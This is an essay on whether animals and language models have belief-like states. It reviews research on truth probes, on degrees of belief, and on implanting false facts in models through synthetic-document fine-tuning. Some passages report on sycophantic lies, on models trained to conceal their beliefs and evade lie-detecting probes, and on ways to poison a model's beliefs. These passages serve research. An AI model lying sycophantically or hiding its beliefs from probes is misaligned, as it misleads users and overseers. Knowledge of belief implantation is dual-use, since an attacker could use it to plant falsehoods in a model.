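The machine walks north when it is thirsty and the pool lies to the north, and south when it has a calf to protect. Testing it on an untrained combination of fact and motive wouldn't reveal that it relies on a table, because the table has an entry for every combination. But the machine doesn't have a decoupled representation of the pool. Although the entry it uses carries information about where the pool is, that entry fits only one history and produces only one movement. No state is present both when the machine goes to drink and when it stays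 away. An intervention would reveal this, since changing an entry would alter one movement after one history, while changing what a real elephant registers about the pool would alter many kinds of behaviour.

By Sterelny's and Papineau's standards, the machine has no belief-like state about the pool. A superficialist who cares only about behaviour has to say that it does. Schwitzgebel says that such views would also attribute beliefs to a figure of solid balsa wood that behaved exactly like a person. His own view also depends on whether the machine is conscious. If it has no experiences, he would count it as an in-between case at best. Simple interpretationism counts the machine as a believer, because supposing that it knows where the pool is and wants to drink predicts its movements very well.

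Many people will feel that the machine believes nothing, and a point Shevlin makes about fiction helps explain why. We can often predict what a character in a novel will do by treating her as if she had beliefs, but this works because the novelist has beliefs and worked out how such a person would act. Similarly, the mechanical elephant's builders had to work out where the pool was in each history and what an elephant would do about it. We can therefore explain our successful predictions by the builders' beliefs, without attributing any to the machine.

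A superficialist can answer that the origin of a creature's tendencies doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel says that a believer need not have any particular causal history. He could add that our intuitions about a machine larger than anything we have encountered aren't very reliable. The two sides partly disagree about whether we should use the word "belief" to predict behavior or to explain it. The table makes no difference to predicting what the machine will do, but it matters a great deal to explaining why the machine does so many sensible things about the same pool.

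For real animals and machines the conflict is less sharp, because none of them could store such a table. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* explains that a purely reflexive organism must often associate many different perceptual states with the same response. An organism that represents what those states have in common can manage with a much smaller table, a point the post credits to Sterelny. So if a real system behaves appropriately across a very wide range of new situations, that is good evidence that it has inner states that serve several purposes. The evidence is weaker if the situations resemble ones the system has met before. A language model's training text may have contained the answers to many questions, so the model may behave like a look-up table for some subjects but not others.

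### A threshold or a scale?

Shevlin suggests describing language models as "minimal cognitive agents", which may have limited states resembling beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He does not decide whether they have full human beliefs, whether they are conscious, or whether their states meet philosophers' stricter conditions for having content.

Shevlin's proposal depends on a distinction between "deep" and "shallow" psychological concepts. Some people report that they can't form mental images but still perform well when asked to rotate an object in their heads. We say that they do the task without mental imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it. Imagery is a relatively deep concept because whether it applies depends on how someone does the task. Shevlin regards belief as shallower, and thus easier to apply to systems built differently from us. Sterelny's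 concept lies between these two. He allows either nerves or computer chips to carry a decoupled representation, but he rules out a look-up table.

Shevlin recognises that a shallow concept of belief might include too much. Dennett, for example, was willing to say that a chess computer believes things about the game. Shevlin replies that the computer's "beliefs" concern one subject and support inferences only within it, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people can put into words. A language model can also combine them to reach new conclusions and, if it controls other software, act on them. But much of what it picks up from a user lasts only for one conversation or belongs to one user's account, and it doesn't suffer as people do when they have to give up a cherished opinion.

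Shevlin therefore prefers to describe beliefs along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they support inferences and how much feeling they involve. Human beliefs vary on these dimensions too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't work out what this would imply about the rest of the world. Some philosophers place the delusion halfway between belief and imagination.

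Schwitzgebel allows for similar in-between cases in machines. He uses "belief\*" for a state that has the behavioural side of belief, whether or not the system is conscious. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that language models of the time lacked a stable belief\* about this but could reasonably be said to have a stable belief\* that Paris is the capital of France. So the same system can be closer to belief on one subject than on another.

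We can't tell from evolution whether there must be a threshold. As Andrews and Radenovic recount, Darwin held that the mental differences between humans and other animals are differences of degree. He had little choice, because he thought traits varied continuously and he wanted to explain the mind by natural selection. Once biologists had linked traits to discrete genes, they could imagine a mutation producing an entirely new mental capacity. Andrews and Radenovic conclude that mental continuity must be tested rather than assumed.

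Decoupling is a matter of degree when measured by response breadth, but Papineau's criterion may provide a threshold, since an animal either uses the same state for more than one motive or has a separate link for each. An animal could meet this criterion and still use the state for only a few motives. An elephant might use its knowledge of pools when it is thirsty and when it is protecting a calf, but not when it needs mud to cool its skin. Its representation would be decoupled, but less widely useful than that of an elephant that could use it for all three.

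It is therefore reasonable to start calling a state belief-like when it can serve more than one motive, but it doesn't follow that the state is literally a belief. Schwitzgebel expects that people will find it convenient to talk about what robots believe and will eventually forget the asterisk, so the literal meaning of "belief" could change without any change in the robots. Whether a state can serve a new motive doesn't depend on how people use the word. If a chess computer could use its record of the board only to win, that record would be at the bottom of the scale. It would be higher if the computer could also use it, without further training, to lose on purpose to a child.

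## Do language models track one fact through many cues?

An elephant can register a pool by the smell of water, a line of reeds or the tracks of other animals, and can still find the pool if one of these cues is missing. A text-only language model receives only sentences, but many different sentences can bear on one fact. We can therefore ask whether the model registers the fact or only the sentences.

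### What counts as a cue

A language model receives text during training and again when someone uses it. In training, thousands of passages may bear on where Paris is, and each is a cue to its location, much as an egg's size and colour are cues for a reed warbler. In use, the prompt may contain new evidence, such as "The rangers found the northern pool dry this morning", or it may only raise a matter covered in training, such as whether Paris is in France. A question about Paris isn't evidence about Paris, but the model still has to register the same fact however someone words the question.

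Suppose a model has a state that registers the pool as north of the ridge. If the state tracks the pool's position robustly, it should support the same verdict on "The pool is north of the ridge" and "The ridge is south of the pool", and the opposite verdict on "The pool is not north of the ridge". Translating the sentences into French should make no difference. Misleading prompts are harder to assess, because a model ought to respond to some of what users tell it. The state should change if a user reports having just walked to the pool and found it south of the ridge, but hardly at all if the user merely insists that it is there.

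A model that answers all these sentences correctly might still have learned each answer separately, like the mechanical elephant with its table. Robust tracking requires a single state that all the sentences engage, so researchers have looked for one in models' activations.

### Is text a hostile environment?

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that words often occur without the things they refer to, because people talk about the past, the future, the merely possible and the fictional. The word "coconut", for example, is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. In Sterelny's terms, text is therefore translucent even when every writer is honest.

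Writers also sometimes mislead for gain, which makes an environment hostile. For example, a hotel owner might post fake reviews of a rival to fool travellers, and a model trained on those reviews would receive the same false cues. The owner could also adapt to the model, by rewriting the reviews until a chatbot stopped recommending the rival. Developers have even more control over a model's cues than the owner does, and more than any predator has over an elephant's. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that whoever chooses a model's training text and prompts could trick it into terrible beliefs, like the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him.

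Having many texts on a subject protects against falsehood only if their errors are independent. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each text is right about it 80% of the time. If three writers checked the claim separately and all endorse it, the chance that it is true is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.985.

If two of them copied the first, the chance is still only 0.8. A thousand copies of one fake review are a single cue.

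Sterelny's terms are harder to apply to language models because they depend on what matters to the organism. A firefly that responds to a false flash dies. In pretraining, a model's only task is to predict text, so correctly predicting a lie counts as success and the fake hotel review does no harm. Falsehood counts against the model only if developers then fine-tune it with ratings that penalise false answers. Whether text is hostile for a language model therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the subject.

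### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark that a model uses to sort sentences into true and false and that helps determine its output. They propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling such a mark belief-like. In the table, a "reading" is the classification that a probe extracts from the activations.

| Condition | Passes | Fails |
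|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Readings are right for most sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" | Readings are right about half the time |
| **Coherence** | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both read as true |
| **Uniformity** | One probe works for both cities and numbers | A probe that works for cities fails for numbers |
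| **Use** | Changing the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes advice about rain worse | Changing it has no effect on any answer |

The accuracy condition covers only matters that are settled and that the model should have picked up from its training text. It excludes free will and whether most people benefit from multivitamins, because nobody could check whether the readings were correct. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. Coherence also requires the method to work on combinations, so a probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" must also be able to read the two joined by "and".

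Accuracy and coherence both concern tracking. Coherence is closer to robust tracking, because two sentences describing the same arrangement of a cup and a dog are two cues to one fact. Use is related to response breadth but demands less, because a state could satisfy it by affecting only one kind of answer.

Uniformity is about how many subjects one method of reading a model's representations can cover, not how many cues or responses go with one fact. An elephant might register pools and lions in quite different ways and still have belief-like states about both. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and grant that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would in some sense have beliefs, though it would lack a single representation of truth. A failure of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief-like states than a failure of coherence.

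### Probes for truth and the word "not"

Researchers train truth probes on statements that they know to be true or false. These models pass information only forwards, so researchers usually record the activations at the end of each statement, where they can reflect all of its words. The probe outputs a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes of this kind with 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. Probes trained on five subjects did fairly well on the sixth, which suggested that what they detected was not specific to one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true,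 so guessing would score 50%. The ranges in the table cover three layers of the network.

| | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, after training on affirmative ones only | Negated statements, after training that included negations on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific facts** | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| **Companies** | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training included the affirmative version of every statement in the test, but the probes still did little better than chance. They failed the coherence condition badly. They had found something that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

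Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that builds in some coherence from the start and needs no labels. It gives a probe pairs of sentences, one affirmative and one negated. If the probe's outputs for the two are *a* and *n*, training minimises

(1 − *a* − *n*)² + min(*a*, *n*)².

The first term penalises a probe whose outputs don't add up to 1, and the second penalises one whose outputs are both near 0.5. But a probe can score almost perfectly without tracking truth at all. If it outputs 0.97 for every affirmative sentence and 0.03 for every negated one, the total penalty is only 0.0009. The actual results were very close to this. At the last layer, the average outputs were 0.968 and 0.035, even though the experimenters had rescaled the activations to hide which sentences contained a negation. Accuracy across training runs was between 50% and 57%.

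Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler responded in 2024 with *Truth is Universal*, which reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. They proposed that truth affects activations along two directions, one of which reverses for negated sentences. A simplified version shows why a probe can do worse than chance. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that draws on both directions gives the score

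*g* × *t* + *p* × *t* × *s*,

where *g* and *p* are the weights it puts on the general direction and on the one that reverses. In affirmative sentences *s* is always +1, so training on them gives the probe no reason to prefer either direction. For negated sentences the score becomes (*g* − *p*) × *t*, and if *p* is larger than *g*, every verdict is wrong.

Which direction dominates depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In their main model, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they mislabeled almost every negated sentence. At layer 7, the direction that reverses for negated sentences accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth,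 and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal by layer 12. In the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probes worked well on negated sentences.

So at least some failures with negation came from reading the activations too early, before the network had combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. This can't explain all the failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used the last few layers of LLaMA 30b. Another possibility is that newer models differ from older ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that whether a probe carries over to negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. It tested this on six subjects, using models from Llama-2-7B to the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that probes carried over strongly across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to harder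 sets of general questions.

### New subjects, new formats and false speakers

Poulis and colleagues studied what makes a set of questions hard for a probe. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it always rates the false statement higher. A probe trained only on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, scored 0.96 on average on simple statements about cities, so the change of subject hardly mattered. But such probes did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three.

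Probes also generalized poorly to longer counting statements. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list grew to five cities. A new probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did carry information about the right answer, but not in the form the first probe used. It is less clear that the models had computed the answers to three-operation sums. Poulis and colleagues didn't check what the models would have answered, and longer statements may be harder to probe for reasons unrelated to truth.

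When the experimenters put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city, the direction that separated true from false in the model's activations became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did far worse when the same statements appeared in a question. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. The model seems to represent truth differently when it is asked to judge a statement than when it only processes one. The representation was therefore not uniform across formats, although the activations carried the information in both cases.

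All these statements were in English. An experimenter could test tracking across languages by training a probe on English sentences and applying it to French translations, including negated ones, at every layer. If the probe failed in the early layers but succeeded in the middle ones, that would suggest that the network represents the words first and their meaning later.

A probe also has to work when the context is misleading. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type at once did well on all of them, so at least one direction separated truth from falsehood throughout, but the narrower probes had not found it. Those probes detected sycophantic lies better in models that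 had only been through pretraining, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the networks represented such lies.

Role-play is a harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. People reviewed all 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes tested failed to pick out the falsehoods, particularly when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given in the same role. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that probes detected prompted lying better in more capable models, but did much worse on models trained to conceal what they believed.

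If an inner state representing the shape of the earth changed whenever a prompt introduced a flat-earther, it would track the character's opinions rather than the earth's actual shape. But the probes that failed may have learned to detect what the speaker would call true, because that always matched the truth in their training examples.

### Shanahan on contact with the world

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that an inner state of a bare language model could be a belief, however well it passed such tests. By a bare model he means the network without the software that turns it into a chatbot. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both say Burundi. Bob could check by looking at a map, asking someone or going there, but the network only computes which words are likely to come next.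 In Shanahan's view, a network can register that "Burundi" is a likely next word in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour without knowing where Burundi is. A word can be likely without stating a fact, as "little" is after "Twinkle, twinkle".

He accepts that a network contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but objects that it can't check its words against anything outside text. He argues that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless the system can update it in response to evidence from that world.

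Levinstein and Herrmann reply that one can't infer how a system works from what training selected it to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, a network might register what is true because that helps it predict what people write. This is a good answer to the claim that a network merely predicts words, but it doesn't address the claim about checking. An elephant confined to a pen can't check whether its pool still holds water either, yet it still believes the pool is there. But the elephant once drank from the pool and could revise its belief if someone let it out, whereas the bare network has only ever had reports.

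In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he never meant to claim that systems built on language models can't have beliefs. He asks when the word "belief" fits without caveats. The word's original setting, he says, is one where someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes over to look, and then acts differently. A simple chatbot can't go and look. A system that takes in images comes closer to that setting, one that can fetch web pages or run programs comes closer still, and one that controls a robot comes closest. Many current systems can do several of these things, so his objection applies less to them than to the chatbots of 2022.

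Contact with the world isn't enough for robust tracking, though. Shanahan's earlier paper notes that a model trained on captioned pictures may label a picture "dog" because it shows a kennel. Such a model has contact with something besides text, but it relies on a single cue, as the cockroach does.

### What is so and what texts usually say

Even if we set Shanahan's objection aside, a probe that works may be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth in any set of statements that researchers can label with confidence, such as being both true and commonly believed, or being what most Westerners believe. Researchers need settled facts to train a probe, and most texts agree on settled facts. Coherence doesn't exclude these properties, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that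 it isn't, always equals 1.

Williams examines whether a structural correspondence could connect a text-only model to the world. In such a correspondence, relations among inner states mirror relations among outer things, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. Researchers have found several in language models. For example, words for similar colours produce similar activations, and simple probes can recover the latitude and longitude of places mentioned in a prompt.

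Such correspondences are easy to find. The distances between points in a frog's pattern of brain activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and we would learn nothing about the frog from that match. Williams therefore also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the inner relations and that its success depend on how well they match the outer ones.

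There is some evidence for the first. In a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, language models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to their activations. When the experimenters added the same list in a prompt about China, it pushed the model towards "Beijing". Adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

The second requirement is harder to meet because texts also reflect the world. How people use "turquoise" and "navy" depends partly on how the colours look. A network could match these patterns of use and match the colours only as a side effect.

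What counts as success also depends on training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but that few people hear of it and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw". If its task is to predict what people write, it has succeeded, but if its task is to name the capital, it has failed. Williams thinks pretraining sets the first task, and fine-tuning on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness makes truth part of the task. His example clarifies what would count as an error, but we can't tell from it which structure the model uses, since the answer is "Warsaw" either way.

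To find that out, he proposes intervening on a model's activations in cases where common word pairings don't match the facts. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", its capital. An experimenter could shift the activations so that the relations between countries and cities more closely match the real capitals, then shift them to match the most common pairings instead, and compare the effects on performance. If matching the real capitals makes the larger difference, the model relies on a structure that corresponds to the world. For a model that has only been through pretraining, performance means predicting text well. The model might do that by first representing the real capital and then adjusting for a speaker who is bad at geography.

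Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true position, and the models became significantly worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't test the rival structure. They also scored the answers against the facts, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

A more direct test would control the training text. Suppose an experimenter invents a valley and trains a model on 100 passages about it. In 95 of them, villagers say that the pool is north of the ridge. The other five give compass bearings and walking times that together imply it is south, but no passage states this. A state that tracks what texts usually say will register the pool as north. If the state instead registers it as south in paraphrases, negations and French, even while the model plays a villager and answers "north",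 then it tracks where the pool is. Finding that the state registers the pool as north would be less informative, because a model that tracks the pool's position could still be misled by 95 false reports.

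## Does one belief govern many responses in a language model?

Suppose a language model has a state that registers the pool as north of the ridge, regardless of the wording or the speaker. That state tracks the pool's location robustly, but it might affect only whether the model labels sentences true or false. To have response breadth, it must also affect the route the model plans for a thirsty traveller, the bets it accepts about the pool and its estimate of how long the walk will take.

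Researchers can test for response breadth without looking inside the network. They can collect many different responses about one matter and check whether a single number accounts for them all. They can also teach the model something new and see which of its other responses change.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected many responses of this kind from nine language models. They used three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each:

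- A profile of a patient from a United States health survey, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease.
- A transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model receives what one innocent player would know and has to judge another player.
- A description of a social science experiment. The model has to judge whether the average result will be higher in one condition than in the other.

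Each case comes with 16 separate prompts. One asks for a probability, such as the probability that the patient is ill. Two offer five options, either ranges of probability or phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 require a yes-or-no decision. One of these asks whether to screen the patient. Four give a threshold for the decision, such as screening if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Four offer a bet that the patient is ill, and four specify how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

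The thresholds, bets and costs are matched so that they imply the same cutoff probability. A bet that wins 9 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 10%. Screening is worth doing if the probability of disease is above 10%, when a missed case is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary test. If a model had a stable degree of belief and maximised its expected points, it would make the same decision in all three framings.

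Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model's answers about each case depend on one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, say, or that the player is a werewolf. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula is

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of *z*).

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50% and negative below that. Each prompt has its own *a* and *b*, which together determine the model's effective threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The value of *b* is always positive and alone measures how sharply the answers change around that threshold.

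One of the patients is a 70-year-old man with no diabetes, high blood pressure or history of cardiovascular disease. As invented values, suppose that *z* is 0.15 for him (log-odds of −1.73) and that the prompt with the 10% threshold has *a* = 6.6 and *b* = 3. The log-odds of "yes" are then 6.6 − (3 × 1.73) ≈ 1.4, so the model recommends screening about 80% of the time. The table extends the calculation to all four thresholds and to a model with a much smaller *b*, assuming that each model's effective threshold is the one in the prompt.

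| Threshold in the prompt | Matching bet | Chance of "yes" if *b* = 3 | Chance of "yes" if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 97% | 65% |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 80% | 56% |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 26% | 46% |
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | 4% | 37% |

Knowing *z* is enough to predict most of the model's decisions when *b* is 3, but it hardly helps when *b* is 0.5, because the probability of either answer is then always close to one half.

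Nobody can observe *z* directly, so Smolin and Wilder estimated it. They fitted *a* and *b* on one set of cases. For each new case, they estimated *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they predicted all 13 decisions from the three answers about probability, and those three answers from the decisions.

For highly capable models, these predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. They also ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both measures were much lower for weaker models. In the best models, the answer to the one question that asked for a probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive value of all the other answers combined.

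In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted one shared *a* and *b* to two framings, such as thresholds and costs, and used the fitted formula to predict answers to the third, such as bets. They did the same across domains, for instance by fitting the formula to answers about kidney patients and Werewolf and then predicting answers about experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation, even when both the framing and the domain were new. The predictions were far less accurate for weaker models.

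Weaker models also changed their effective thresholds with the framing, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. As Smolin and Wilder point out, this may be risk aversion, so it doesn't prove that these models lack stable degrees of belief. The strongest models hardly showed the effect.

These results partly meet Papineau's criterion, which requires the response to vary with the motive. In the example, the same belief of 15% leads to screening when a missed case is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary test, but not when it is 4 times as bad. But there are two reasons for caution. First, the language model's training text must have contained plenty of bets, so the experiment doesn't test untrained combinations of fact and motive, even when the framing was new to the formula. Second, a higher *z* favours "yes" in all 13 decisions, and no prompt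 gave the model a reason to do the opposite, the way a calf gives the elephant a reason to walk south. A Werewolf prompt could do this by asking the model how to vote as the werewolf's secret ally.

### What the hidden number could be

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from outputs and never located it in a network, so it could summarise several separate processes. Sixteen doctors who have never met but have read the same patients' files will agree about most patients. One number per patient will predict their decisions fairly well, even though the doctors share no common state. Similarly, a language model might have a separate route from the patient's profile to each kind of answer.

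Some of the findings are evidence against very different routes. If one doctor paid most attention to age and another to blood pressure, a single number would summarize their opinions poorly. Smolin and Wilder gave each case two hidden numbers, and the predictions barely improved. They also found that in highly capable models, a decision added little information beyond *z* about whether the patient was ill. So if such a model has separate routes, they weigh the evidence in much the same way.

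The prompts also included an instruction to give reasoning before answering. A model might write that the patient has roughly a 15% chance of being ill and then apply the threshold to that figure. That written estimate would then partly serve the function of a belief.

To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then sampled five probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the passages. Answers that followed the same passage predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages, though even those usually had some predictive value. The hidden number therefore seems to reflect both something common to all runs of the model and something that forms as it reasons.

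Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Those results may be enough for an interpretationist, who cares only whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour. Sterelny's account requires a single state to produce the answers, and the best evidence for that would be showing that changing the state changes the answers.

### Implanting a false fact

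In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, usually implanting one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training text ended, so nothing in that text contradicted them. Others, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, contradicted minor recent news. A third group consisted of technical-sounding claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

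They compared three methods of implanting a fact:

- **Prompting** states the fact in the model's instructions. Another language model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the experimenters used the one that worked best.
- **Direct editing** alters selected weights to replace one association with another, for instance to link the best temperature for baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Training on synthetic documents** fine-tunes the model on articles, textbooks and other texts that a language model has written as if the fact were true. The experimenters used 40,000 of these, each about 500 word pieces long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

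To test for breadth, the experimenters gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered but the question didn't state it. A model that had learned the false baking temperature had to program a smart oven, explain the safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the experimenters set aside ambiguous responses.

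Models given the false facts through prompting or synthetic documents used them in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were very implausible. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

The success of the synthetic documents is the more impressive result because they changed the models' responses on tests very unlike the training. The documents resembled textbooks and news reports, but some of the tests were programming tasks with software tools. The documents were also all in English, yet the models gave the false answers just as often to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

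Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents and varied how diverse the documents were, from paraphrases of a single description to texts of many kinds. Models trained on paraphrases stated the fact about as well as the others when asked directly, but they were much worse at using it to answer indirect questions. Tests with only direct questions would have missed this difference.

An implanted fact can also affect too many responses. Models trained on synthetic documents alone sometimes brought up the fact where it wasn't relevant. For instance, a model given a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for a nerve disease, might mention the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. A state that affects unrelated responses like this has broad effects, but it doesn't guide behaviour the way a belief does. Adding the web pages reduced the problem. So did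 starting each document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict, which seems to have taught the model to raise the subject mainly after that marker.

### Pressure, pretence and probes

A model might use a false fact in many responses because it is playing along, as prompted models often were. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, though they had rejected it. When the experimenters told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model gave the true result, but the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed.

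Models trained on documents also held to most of their implanted facts through four rounds of argument with another language model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, no more than 10% of its chains of reasoning switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact.

Slocum and colleagues tested for pretence by telling the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model did so convincingly when asked ordinary questions. But when a false answer would have caused real harm, it used the false fact much less than models trained on documents did, at least for technical claims and minor news. The trained models kept using the fact despite a strong reason to answer correctly, as one would expect if they registered it as true. Raising the stakes in this way is closer to changing a model's motive than rewording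 a question is.

A belief should respond to evidence, so holding firm under argument isn't always good. The trained models gave up their false facts much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model readily accepted a detailed false account, although it already had the correct information. Both results may come from a general tendency to accept whatever an authoritative source has just stated.

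Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, whether the experimenters had used prompting or documents to implant the claims. Prompted models abandoned their claims easily, so these classifications are weak evidence of how firmly a model believes something.

Slocum and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all the claims about events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about earlier news. The model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can pick out, because the probe may be responding to the style of the synthetic documents, which used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did.

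### The inverse-cube law of gravity

The false law of gravity shaped some of the model's responses but not others. By Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance, so two bodies attract each other a quarter as strongly when they are twice as far apart. By an inverse-cube law, they would attract each other an eighth as strongly. After training on documents that described an inverse-cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems. Beliefs about gravity also affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the experimenters showed the model a text that relied on the inverse-cube law and asked what was false in it, the model could identify the law as the mistake.

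Perhaps the model had one state for solving problems and another for criticising texts, much as a frog uses one kind of visual information to catch prey and another to avoid obstacles. Neither state would then be broad, even though the model as a whole used the false law of gravity in many tasks.

It is also possible that the model had two rival states, each fairly broad. Its original training had included a great deal of physics, and the new documents may have added the inverse-cube law without removing the inverse-square law. The state that guided a response would then depend on the prompt. Other results fit this explanation. When models had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false versions of a very implausible fact, they tended to reject the false one. Models rarely shifted position while reasoning about such a fact, but when they did, it was usually towards the true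 version.

A single uncertain belief could have produced both responses too. The critique prompt stated that another model with some false beliefs had written the text, and this is evidence. Suppose the model is 90% sure of the inverse-cube law, and the text contains two other claims of which it is 99% sure. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.882,

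so the chance that at least one is false is about 0.118. The chance that the law is true but one of the other claims is false is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.018. Once the model learns that the text contains a mistake, the probability of the law falls to 0.018 / 0.118, or about 15%. A perfectly consistent believer could therefore use the law in a calculation and, a moment later, pick it out as the likeliest error.

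This explanation also fits what happened with more plausible facts. Given the same kind of prompt about the Kansas vote, the trained model identified a detail about a six-week abortion ban as wrong and repeated that the amendment had passed. That was the right detail to reject if the model was more confident about the vote's result than about the ban.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the prompt. The model would read one text that uses the inverse-cube law and another that uses the inverse-square law, and assess each without any hint that it contained a mistake. If the model still rejected the inverse-cube law while using it in calculations, the claim that it has a single uncertain belief would be hard to defend. If it accepted the inverse-cube law, the original contradiction would have come largely from the wording of the request.

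### From reactions to beliefs about oneself

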